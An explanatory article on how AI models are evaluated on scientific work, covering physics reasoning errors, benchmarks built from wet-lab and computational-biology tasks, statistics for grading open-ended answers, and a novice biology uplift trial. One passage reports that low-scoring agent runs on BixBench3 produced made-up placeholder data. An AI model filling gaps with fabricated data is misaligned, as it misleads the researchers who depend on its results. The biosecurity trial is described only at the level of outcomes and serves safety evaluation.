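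In other cases, the model **overlooks possibilities that the question allows**. It accepted a claim that a system of electrons is superconducting, although the question allowed the electrons' rate of hopping between sites to be zero, which would make superconductivity impossible. On a CritPt problem about particles responding to light, all four attempts left out the complex phase of certain parameters, which can change the sign of the result.

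The third problem is that the model **applies a valid result where it doesn't hold**. One question is about an exploding projectile. While the fragments are in the air, their centre of mass follows the path that the intact projectile would have taken. But the fragments can land at different times, so their average landing position can differ from where the intact projectile would have landed. In all four attempts, the model used some form of the argument that the average landing position must be unchanged because the centre of mass stays on its original path.

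For example, a projectile is 20 m up, at the top of its path, and moving horizontally at 10 m/s. If it stayed whole, with gravity at 10 m/s², it would land after 2 seconds, 20 m further on. But it splits into two equal pieces, one thrown upwards at 15 m/s and the other downwards at the same speed. The lower piece lands after 1 second, 10 m away, and the upper piece after 4 seconds, 40 m away. Their average distance is 25 m, which is 5 m further than the whole projectile would have travelled.

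### Knowledge, attention or understanding?

Missing knowledge explains few of these examples. The model had both the symmetry factors and the centre-of-mass theorem. When it added up the wrong quantities, it did the physics but didn't answer the question asked. It made this mistake four times out of four, so a strong habit of finishing such calculations in the usual way would explain it better than a lapse of attention, which in a person would be expected to come and go.

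The projectile error and the failure to consider zero hopping come closer to failures of understanding on the ability account, because w-questions test whether the model knows when an explanation applies. But a single answer, right or wrong, can't settle whether the model understands. A useful next step would be to ask it whether the fragments land at the same time. If it then saw the problem and corrected its answer, it would have the relevant understanding but not use it reliably. If it defended the original argument, the case for a real gap in understanding would be much stronger.

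Experts make the same kinds of mistakes, and some of the clearest examples are in the benchmarks' own reference answers. One UGPhysics question asks whether a particle on a spring with friction can, for some starting conditions, return to its equilibrium position sooner with less friction than the critical amount. The reference answer is no, but a particle released from rest with very little friction swings through the equilibrium position quickly, while one with critical friction only creeps towards it. The author applied a valid textbook result outside its scope. Critical friction brings the particle to rest fastest without overshooting, but the question didn't rule out overshooting. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the right answer. In the earlier question about magnetic spins, the author's answer overlooked a case the question allowed, in which one of the fields is zero.

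People also sometimes answer the question they expected instead of the one they were asked. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about a made-up event involving a treaty, three named a real treaty.

These examples don't show that experts and models go wrong equally often. Auditors found the faulty reference answers because they were looking for them, and the people who wrote those answers had also written the questions. Comparing error rates would require giving physicists and models the same new questions, with the same time and tools, and including variants in which a familiar result no longer applies. Middlebrooks reports in *Does AI understand what it produces?* that de Regt is exploring a common measure of understanding for people and AI systems, which would make such a comparison easier to interpret.

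## Do higher scores predict better scientific work?

A laboratory choosing between two models may care only about which is more useful, whether or not either understands genetics. Benchmark scores help it choose only if higher-scoring models also tend to do better work. Psychologists call this predictive validity. A university admissions test has it if applicants with higher marks go on to do better in their degrees.

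Developers often assume that higher benchmark scores predict better scientific work, at least to some extent. When OpenAI announced FrontierScience, it wrote that the most important benchmark is the novel discoveries AI helps to generate, and that its test "sits upstream of that". The assumption is plausible, but there is very little evidence for or against it.

### What evidence would show it?

The obvious check is to test the same models on both the benchmark and scientific work, then see whether the rankings agree. The models should be about the same age, because nearly everything about language models improves from year to year. GPQA scores from 2023 to 2026 would therefore correlate with almost any other skill, including skills unrelated to science. But leading models of the same age now score too close together on older tests such as GPQA Diamond for this comparison to show much.

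An easy test can predict how models will rank on a realistic one even if they all score lower on the realistic one. If every model lost 30 points, for example, the order would stay the same. The easy test has poor predictive validity when the order changes, or when models that tie on it differ widely in the quality of their scientific work.

Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, came closest to testing this directly. Experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics broke research projects, such as finding new ways to make the antimalarial drug artemisinin, into recurring tasks. They then assembled 1,125 multiple-choice or exact-match questions about these tasks. Models also had to carry out whole projects by proposing hypotheses, testing them with simulations or experiments, and revising them.

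GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA Diamond, while the best scores on the new questions ranged from 60% to 75%, depending on the subject. Within chemistry, GPT-5 scored 85% at planning how to make a molecule but only 23% at working out a molecule's structure from its magnetic resonance spectrum. On the full projects, the best model changed from one project to the next, and models did promising work on some projects despite scoring poorly on the related questions. Song and colleagues attribute this to guided exploration and serendipity. A model that gets feedback can discard several bad guesses and keep a good one, which a single question doesn't allow. So for these 2025 models, even scores on questions drawn from a project didn't reliably predict how the project would go.

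### Tests closer to laboratory work

OpenAI's BioBasicsBench, released in November 2026, has 100 tasks from everyday wet-lab work (experiments with biological samples). OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that benchmarks built from published figures may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images that scientists deal with daily. The tasks therefore use raw gel images, bacterial plates, microscope pictures and instrument readings. A model has to read the data, spot mistakes and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

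According to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese press report, GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%. The two models have nearly the same score on GPQA Diamond, so those scores would not have predicted the 23-point gap.

Edison Scientific, a company that builds AI systems for research, released a much longer test, *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026), in August 2026. Its 20 tasks are based on published papers in computational biology. For each task, the agent receives the paper's raw data (67 gigabytes on average), a research objective and a general plan of analysis. It must build the analysis itself and produce between 4 and 14 outputs, such as a table of genes that are more active in one condition than another. A program compares each output with the published one, and the score is the share that the agent reproduced faithfully.

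GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the 13 models, at 0.48, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 0.47. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. Each model ran only once per task, so gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 don't show that one model is better. Models with similar totals often succeeded on different tasks.

In the physics audit, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5% on the corrected CritPt problems and Kimi K3 scored only 66.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol had a large lead in theoretical physics but apparently none in computational biology. This isn't very surprising, since the subjects are so different, but people do use scores in one science as a sign of general scientific ability.

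Edison released LABBench2 in February 2026. *LABBench2* (Laurent, 2026) presents it as the successor to LAB-Bench, with similar broad categories of biology task. It describes the older benchmark as a move beyond pure knowledge to real-world work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead groups LAB-Bench with tests of factual knowledge and short tasks in structured digital settings. Both descriptions can be right, because a task can come from real research and still be short and structured.

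AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), also from November 2026, connected seven models to two automated laboratories. Most of the optimisation tasks gave a model 12 rounds of experiments to find a recipe, such as a mixture of solutions with a given colour. DeepTech深科技 reports that GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 on optimisation in simulation and 16.46 on the real machines. The ranking of the models also depended on the conditions. Gemini had the best score for optimising experiments, but when the liquid-handling equipment developed a hidden error partway through, it recovered in none of its three runs. Across all the models, 12 of 20 such runs recovered.

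### Missing knowledge or poor execution?

Few of the failures in these tests look like ignorance of textbook science. In one BioBasicsBench task, Astra correctly distinguished two patterns of bands on a gel but matched them to the wrong experiments and picked the wrong bacterial colony. In another, it missed some colonies on a plate, counted empty spots as colonies, and overcounted by about 12%.

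BixBench3 supplies the general method, so it mostly tests execution. Koch had a language model label what went wrong in each run. The lowest-scoring quarter of runs were about twice as likely as average to have stopped early or got stuck repeating a failed step. Failed software setup and made-up placeholder data were also more common in low-scoring runs. The labelling model had access to the grades, which may have inflated the number of faults it found in bad runs, though early stops are easy to verify.

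The scores by stage suggest that many runs went wrong near the start. Models averaged 0.30 on outputs that come straight from the raw data and 0.24 on those that need three or more stages of analysis. If a late output can be right only when the earlier ones are, then agents that got the first stage right usually got the rest right too. This inference is rough, because some late results can survive small earlier mistakes and the mix of tasks differs between stages.

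Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, tried to separate knowledge from its use. In their benchmark, which is unrelated to Edison's despite the name, an agent receives the records a real laboratory had at a decision point and must say what to do next. Each of the 20 tasks has 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Agents met 47% of the criteria about identifying something, but only 21% of those about choosing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

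The researchers then retested Astra on five decisions that every agent had got wrong, adding one sentence to each prompt that pointed to evidence Astra already had. Astra got all five right. In one case, four of the five agents had designed the experiment the laboratory wanted but ranked it second. In the added sentence, the researchers told Astra to put first "the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander", and its score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20.

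Astra evidently had the facts it needed, but the hint also supplied some of the judgement, since much of an experienced scientist's contribution is knowing which consideration matters. The evidence is only five single runs from a company that sells this kind of data, and the laboratory's choice may not have been the only good one.

Older models showed a similar pattern. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) found that they could retrieve relevant knowledge but often failed to calculate with it or combine sources. Their laboratory plans left out steps or put them in the wrong order. These failures could also be considered gaps in knowledge of how to do things rather than of facts, though there is no sharp line between the two kinds of knowledge.

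AISLE has a clearer example of unused knowledge. In one run, Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different result and concluded that the system had changed. But it kept mixing measurements from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round.

### 153 novices in a real laboratory

Safety evaluators have to predict how much a model would help a person with little training, which is harder than predicting the model's own performance. Hong and colleagues measured this in a randomised trial between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

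Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks without human guidance. The main outcome was whether they completed three core tasks that together model a way of producing a virus. Assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the core set, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

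Other results suggest a modest benefit. On cell culture, one of the three core tasks, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059) on a one-sided test, which is more lenient than a two-sided one. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The model group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but these results are not independent, because anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

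The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, gives a very different impression. On its written questions, leading models outscored expert virologists. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The written test compares a model's answers with an expert's. The trial measures

uplift = success rate with a model − success rate without one = 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points.

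A model could know more than any virologist and still provide no uplift if its users asked the wrong questions, lacked the manual skill to follow its advice, or could have found the same advice online.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that manual skill was only part of the obstacle, although many people had taken the trial to show that it was the whole obstacle. They looked at one task in which participants first had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then do the work by hand.

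| Stage | People in the model group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The original analysis counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, but many of them requested several and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people succeeded, which suggests that about 21% of people with a workable plan could carry it out on the original count of 56, or 41% on the new count of 29. If all 60 people who requested materials had had a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose the right materials may also have had better manual skills.

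Some of the trial's failures therefore came from wrong or missing knowledge in models that developers had released as their best. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. A new trial could well find a larger effect, but improvements in the models' written advice are only indirect evidence of that, for the same reason that the written virology test was.

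### Why safety evaluators still use written tests

Written tests are fast and cheap, and evaluators can run them before a model's release without laboratory participants. The trial took eight weeks of laboratory work, and its results appeared about six months after the last session, which is longer than developers take to release a new model.

Low scores on a written test are also more informative than high ones. A model that can't answer basic questions about a procedure is unlikely to guide a novice through it, provided the evaluators tried hard to get good answers from it. A high score removes that reassurance but doesn't show how much a real user would gain. It is a good reason to run a more expensive study or add safeguards in the meantime.

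Developers are adding tests that go beyond established knowledge. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, in which a model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a given hypothesis. The 21 results come from seven academics who haven't yet shared them publicly, so the model is very unlikely to have memorised them. With so few results, the score could have a standard error of about 11 percentage points if each prediction were counted as right or wrong. Another evaluation measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone. AISLE's results are a reason to interpret this evaluation cautiously, because success in simulation may not carry over to real equipment.

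### Open problems in mathematics and physics

The best evidence that models with high test scores can also do real research comes from mathematics, where models have proved open results and settled long-standing conjectures. Ansari and colleagues cite work on a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart, and on a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, about when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed.

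The physics auditors then gave several open problems in theoretical physics to GPT-based agents of the kind that had succeeded on mathematical conjectures. The agents made considerably less progress than such agents had in mathematics and didn't fully solve any of the problems, even though GPT-5.6 Sol had scored close to 90% on most of the corrected physics benchmarks.

One likely reason is that mathematical answers are easier to check. To verify a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a reader confirms that the Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant and that two different inputs give the same output. These checks are routine, even though finding the formulas is extremely hard. For longer arguments, a proof-checking program can verify every step.

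A weak problem-solver becomes much more effective when its answers are easy to check. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 2% chance of being right. With a perfect checker, 100 independent attempts will produce a correct answer with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Without a checker, an attempt picked at random has only a 2% chance of being right. Much of the benefit is lost if the checker is even slightly faulty. If it accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, it will accept about two right answers and five wrong ones per hundred attempts, so an accepted answer is right less than a third of the time.

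The same checks can also provide feedback during training, which may partly explain why models became so good at mathematics.

Factors other than checkability probably contribute to the gap. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* lists theoretical physics alongside mathematics as a field where people can check ideas rigorously without physical experiments. But a proof checker only confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. A physicist also has to decide which assumptions describe the system, and GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes in the audit included applying results outside their scope. The auditors' problems may also have been harder, and "several" is a small sample. Models have helped produce new physics when experts guided them or checked their work, and Ansari and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Brenner and colleagues on solving an open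 problem in theoretical physics this way.

Checking an idea in biology usually requires an experiment, but automation can make that easier too. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, in which GPT-5 proposed recipes for making proteins outside living cells and a robotic laboratory tested them. Six rounds of testing, covering more than 36,000 recipes, cut the cost of production by 40%. Models did much worse on the AISLE tasks, most of which allowed 12 rounds of experiments. The two projects differ in many other ways, but a model that can test thousands of recipes at a time can make far more wrong guesses and still find a good recipe.

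## How can a test of open-ended scientific answers be built and checked?

Suppose a hospital's genetics department wants to know which language model its staff should use for questions about inherited disease. It can't tell from any published score, so it decides to write its own test with free-text answers.

Copying a typical benchmark would be a mistake. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences up to 2024. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what its developers said it did. Most (81%) used exact matching for at least some of their scoring. These percentages are approximate, since reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. The survey also leaves out benchmarks that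 companies released without peer review.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to developers: define what the benchmark measures, measure only that, choose representative questions, acknowledge the limits of reused material, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse the errors, and justify the claim that the score is valid. This is sensible advice for any benchmark, but developers scoring open-ended answers need more detail.

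### Writing the questions and reference answers

The department should first write down the claim that the score has to support. "The model can calculate and explain carrier risks for single-gene diseases, using the information a genetic counsellor would have" is specific enough for the writers to know what to include, while "The model understands genetics" is too vague. Calculating and explaining should get separate scores.

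The questions should then resemble the ones staff will ask. In the survey, 27% of benchmarks took at least some of their questions from easily available sources. Bean and colleagues point out that an exam designed to be taken without a calculator uses convenient numbers, so it can't show how well a model handles awkward ones. The carrier question has this flaw because its disease rate of 1/400 has a tidy square root, which the rates in a clinic usually don't.

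Each question also has to be specific enough to answer without options. The multiple-choice version of the carrier question ruled out the approximation 2q, because its result, 40/400, wasn't an option. A free-text version has to ask for the exact proportion.

The scoring method depends on the type of answer:

| Type of answer | Example | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Number or formula | The share of carriers | A program with a stated tolerance, then a language model for the answers it rejects |
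| Short phrase | Why the formula fails when cousins often marry | Answer matching against a reference and accepted variants |
| Several valid answers | Genotype counts for 100 people who are not in equilibrium | A program that tests the required property |
| Extended argument | Advice to a couple with an incomplete family history | A rubric |

For the first two types, the writers should list accepted variants (0.095, 9.5%, 19/200) and near misses to reject (0.10, 0.0475). Trial answers from several models will turn up variants the writers missed.

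A rubric needs penalties as well as points. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) subtract any penalties from the points earned, divide the result by the maximum number of points, and keep the score between 0 and 1. With a four-point penalty for dangerous misinformation, the earlier reply claiming that carriers will develop the cancer in old age would drop from 10 points to 6 and fail. Their software also lets the grader report that it cannot assess a criterion, so it doesn't have to guess.

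Next, independent experts should answer every question before they see the reference answer. FrontierScience's reviewers read each question together with its answer and worked solution, and Wang and colleagues discarded the question if the writer and reviewer couldn't agree. This kind of review catches many errors, but someone who has just read a plausible derivation of 19/400 can easily overlook the missing factor of two. If two experts independently get 38/400, the reference answer is probably wrong, but if they disagree with each other as well as with the writer, the question is probably vague.

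This would take two experts a combined 360 to 600 hours for 60 research tasks that take three to five hours each. Checking a random sample would take less time. If the experts check 50 questions and find no faults, the department can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of all the questions are faulty.

Dropping every question that current models get right makes a test harder, but it also tends to keep questions with wrong reference answers, as the expert audits showed. It can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI filtered FrontierScience with its own models, so Wang and colleagues expect the benchmark to be biased against OpenAI's models.

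### Correcting for the grader's errors

Dev and colleagues advise developers to validate automatic graders against domain experts before using them. For the genetics test, experts should mark a random sample of answers from every model, without knowing which model wrote an answer or how the grader marked it. Two experts should mark some of the same answers so that the department can use Scott's π to measure how well they agree with each other.

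A grader's performance elsewhere is a poor substitute for this check. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Gemini 3 Flash with human markers on 819 decisions about whether a student's chemistry answer met a criterion, and the model agreed with the markers on 78.0%. Giving it five marked examples raised agreement to 80.7%, but 32 decisions that had been right became wrong.

The experts' marks give two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If θ is the model's true accuracy, the earlier formula for a measured (or observed) score becomes

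observed = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms in θ gives

observed = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity,

and so

θ = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers.

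Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 accepts 60% of a model's answers. Then

θ = (0.60 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.85 ≈ 0.59.

The correction is tiny because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Of 100 answers, about 59 are correct, and the grader rejects three of these and accepts four of the 41 wrong ones. This grader's raw score is too high for models with a true accuracy below 67% and too low for models above it.

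Now suppose a strict rule-based checker never accepts a wrong answer but rejects half of the correct ones, and accepts 40% overall. Then

θ = (0.40 + 1 − 1) / (0.50 + 1 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

The model is right twice as often as its raw score suggests.

### Why every model needs its own error rates

The same grader can have different error rates for different models. For example, a grader that can't parse fractions will have lower sensitivity for a model that often writes them.

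*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much this can matter. In that study, Mistral Large graded two small models' reasoning on MMLU-Pro biology questions without seeing the reference answers or the answer letters the models finally chose.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Grader's sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Grader's specificity | 0.35 | 0.40 |
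| Raw score | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Score corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% |

Gemma was about five points better than Qwen, but its raw score was 13 points lower. Correcting both scores with Qwen's error rates widened that gap to 33 points. Correcting Gemma's score with its own error rates didn't give a usable result either, since the 95% interval for its corrected accuracy ran from 0% to 100%. The formula divides by the sum of sensitivity and specificity minus 1. For Gemma that sum is only 1.09, so the formula divides by 0.09, which magnifies small errors in the estimates.

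This is an extreme case. The grader judged whether the reasoning was sound, while "true accuracy" counted correct answer letters, so some of the grader's apparent errors may have been correct rejections of lucky guesses. A grader with a reference answer should do much better, but the department can't know whether that grader's error rates are similar across models until it measures them.

A single agreement rate can't replace the two error rates, because it doesn't show whether the grader's errors raise or lower a model's score. If a grader agrees with experts on 95% of answers for each of two models, it could raise one model's score by five points and lower the other's by five. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) conclude in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that agreement alone guarantees the correct ranking of two models only if their true scores differ by more than twice the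 disagreement rate, or ten points in this example.

### Combining a few expert marks with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference uses the same expert marks to measure the average difference between automatic and expert marks, rather than two error rates. It then subtracts that difference from the average automatic mark.

Suppose experts mark 200 random answers from one model and accept 61%. The grader accepts 63% of the same answers and 60% of 1,000 others. It is two points too generous on the answers that experts checked, so the estimate is 60% − 2% = 58%. Equivalently,

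estimate = expert average + λ × (automatic average on the 1,000 − automatic average on the 200),

with λ = 1. This version shows where the extra information comes from. The grader accepted more of the 200 than of the 1,000, which suggests that the experts happened to get a slightly better batch of answers, and the formula adjusts for that. A smaller λ gives the grader less influence, and λ = 0 ignores it. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the automatic marks are biased. The method also works for rubric points, whereas the correction above is for marks that are simply right or wrong.

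Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the error-rate correction for large samples. The table applies the published variance formulas to the two cases above, with 200 expert marks and automatic marks on 1,000 other answers. Each figure is half the width of the 95% interval, in percentage points.

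| Method | Observed 0.60, true 0.59 | Observed 0.40, true 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert marks only | ±6.8 | ±5.5 |
| Error-rate correction | ±5.5 | ±13.8 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ±4.8 | ±7.4 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | ±4.3 | ±5.1 |

With the strict checker, the error-rate correction is much less precise than averaging the experts' 200 marks alone. Even with the best λ, the strict checker's 1,000 automatic marks add only as much precision as about 30 extra expert marks would, compared with about 300 for the better grader.

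Unlike the basic form of prediction-powered inference, the error-rate correction doesn't need a random sample of expert-marked answers. Lee and colleagues show that it still works if the expert-marked answers contain a different share of correct ones from the rest, provided that the grader's error rates are the same in both groups. The department could therefore give its experts extra wrong answers to mark, to estimate the grader's specificity more precisely.

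Both methods still need experts. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the grader is no more accurate than the model it is grading, no unbiased method can cut the number of expert marks needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when leading models graded much weaker ones. Giving the grader a reference answer can help, as it does in answer matching. With either method, the experts' mistakes also carry over into the corrected score.

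### How precise is the score?

Even with perfect grading, a score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. If a model passes 15 of 60 tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 60) ≈ 0.056,

and the 95% interval is 25% ± 1.96 × 5.6, or roughly ±11 percentage points. A score of 25% on FrontierScience's 60 research tasks is therefore compatible with a success rate anywhere from 14% to 36% on similar tasks. An interval this wide can't separate GPT-5.2 from GPT-5.1, which scored about 19%.

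*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that this formula usually understates the uncertainty on small benchmarks. The problem is worst for scores near 0% or 100%. For example, GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of 50 TheoPhysEval questions correctly, and the formula would give an interval from 94% to an impossible 102%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, runs from about 90% to just under 100%.

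Models tend to find the same questions hard, so when two models answer the same questions, the department should compare them question by question. Suppose they score 60% and 65% on 500 questions. Treating the scores as independent gives a difference of 5 ± 6 points, which could be chance. If the correlation between their marks is 0.5, comparing them question by question gives 5 ± 4.2 points, and the second model is probably better. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this gain in precision "free".

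**Repeated attempts** reduce only the part of the error that comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, four attempts per question halve the variance, and unlimited attempts would cut it by two thirds. On 60 questions, the interval shrinks from about ±12.7 points with one attempt to ±8.9 with four, and never below ±7.3. Treating four attempts at 60 questions as 240 separate questions would understate the interval at ±6.3, which is narrower than even unlimited attempts could make it.

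**Related questions** cause the opposite problem, because they add less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on school mathematics problems made by changing the details in templates. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates.

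By the usual approximation, groups of V related questions widen the interval by a factor of √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between marks within a group. In Qiu's pilot data ρ was 0.74, so for groups of ten the factor is √7.66 ≈ 2.8, and 100 problems give a score about as precise as 13 unrelated ones would. The measured increase was even larger, mainly because the comparison test used a large share of all the available templates, which made its scores unusually stable. Ten carrier questions with different disease rates would probably behave like one of these groups. Programming tasks from the same software project had a typical ρ of only about 0.03, so a shared source doesn't always widen the interval this much.

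**Item response theory** is a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability together with each question's difficulty. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(t − d))),

where t is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a = 2 and d = 1, a model with ability 0 succeeds 12% of the time and one with ability 2 succeeds 88% of the time.

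This can change a conclusion if models answered different questions, since a score of 60% on hard questions may reflect more ability than 70% on easy ones. It can also expose faulty questions. If weak models tend to get a question right and strong ones get it wrong, a is negative and an expert should check the reference answer. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), which uses methods of this kind, estimated models' accuracy on all of MMLU from 100 selected questions with an average error below 2%. But estimating a and d requires results from many models. The genetics department, with perhaps five models and 60 questions, should report only accuracy.

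The choice of grader adds another source of error. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade AI research assistants on 65 questions. Both put Gemini's assistant ahead of OpenAI's, although the gap was statistically significant with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader (p = 0.003) but not with Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.219). Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* that ignoring the choice of grader and prompt made standard errors 53–70% too small in two applications. Adding questions doesn't fix this, so the department should regrade at least a sample with a second model and a reworded prompt.

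A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recommends checking whether a benchmark's scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, and whether those correlations distinguish that ability from others. For example, scores on a carrier-risk test should correlate more strongly with scores on other genetics tests than with scores on programming tests. With only five models, these correlations would be very uncertain, and the department would learn more by asking counsellors to try the two best models on real cases.

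### What to publish and what to keep private

Fiedler gives a checklist for reporting scores from a language-model grader. Combined with the other problems that affect scores on scientific benchmarks, it suggests that a published score should come with:

- the claim it is meant to support, and how the developers chose the questions, including any models they used to filter them
- the number of questions, the number of independent sources they came from, and the attempts per question
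- the tested model's version, reasoning effort and access to tools
- the grader, its full prompt and software settings, and whether it saw a reference answer
- the number of expert marks for each model, the grader's sensitivity and specificity with intervals, and whether the score is corrected
- a 95% interval, with a note of which sources of error it covers
- the version of the benchmark and any known faults.

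Publishing the answers and marks for individual questions is even more useful, because outsiders can compare models question by question and look for grading errors. However, this usually means publishing the questions too, which may end up in training data.

Public questions are easier to correct, as the audit of PHYBench showed. Keeping answers private, as CritPt does, makes them harder to memorise but also harder for outsiders to check. Even then, privacy is incomplete when a model is tested through a company's servers, because the company receives the questions.

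A common compromise is to publish some questions and hold back the rest. OpenAI released 160 FrontierScience questions and kept the others to track contamination. A model that has memorised the public questions should do better on them than on the private ones, but the two sets may also differ in difficulty because experts selected the public questions as the best of the collection. Both sets are also small, so chance could produce a gap. With 60 public research tasks and about 140 private ones, a model that scores around 25% would need a gap of about 13 points to make chance an unlikely explanation.

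The genetics department can avoid the first weakness by splitting its questions at random. It should keep all variants of a question on the same side of the split, because a model trained on one carrier question has effectively been trained on the others. It can also add a canary string to the public file, which is a unique piece of text that helps developers find the file and remove it from their training data. The department could let an outside geneticist inspect the questions, references and marks in the private half under a confidentiality agreement. Once the department has written replacements, it could publish all of this material.
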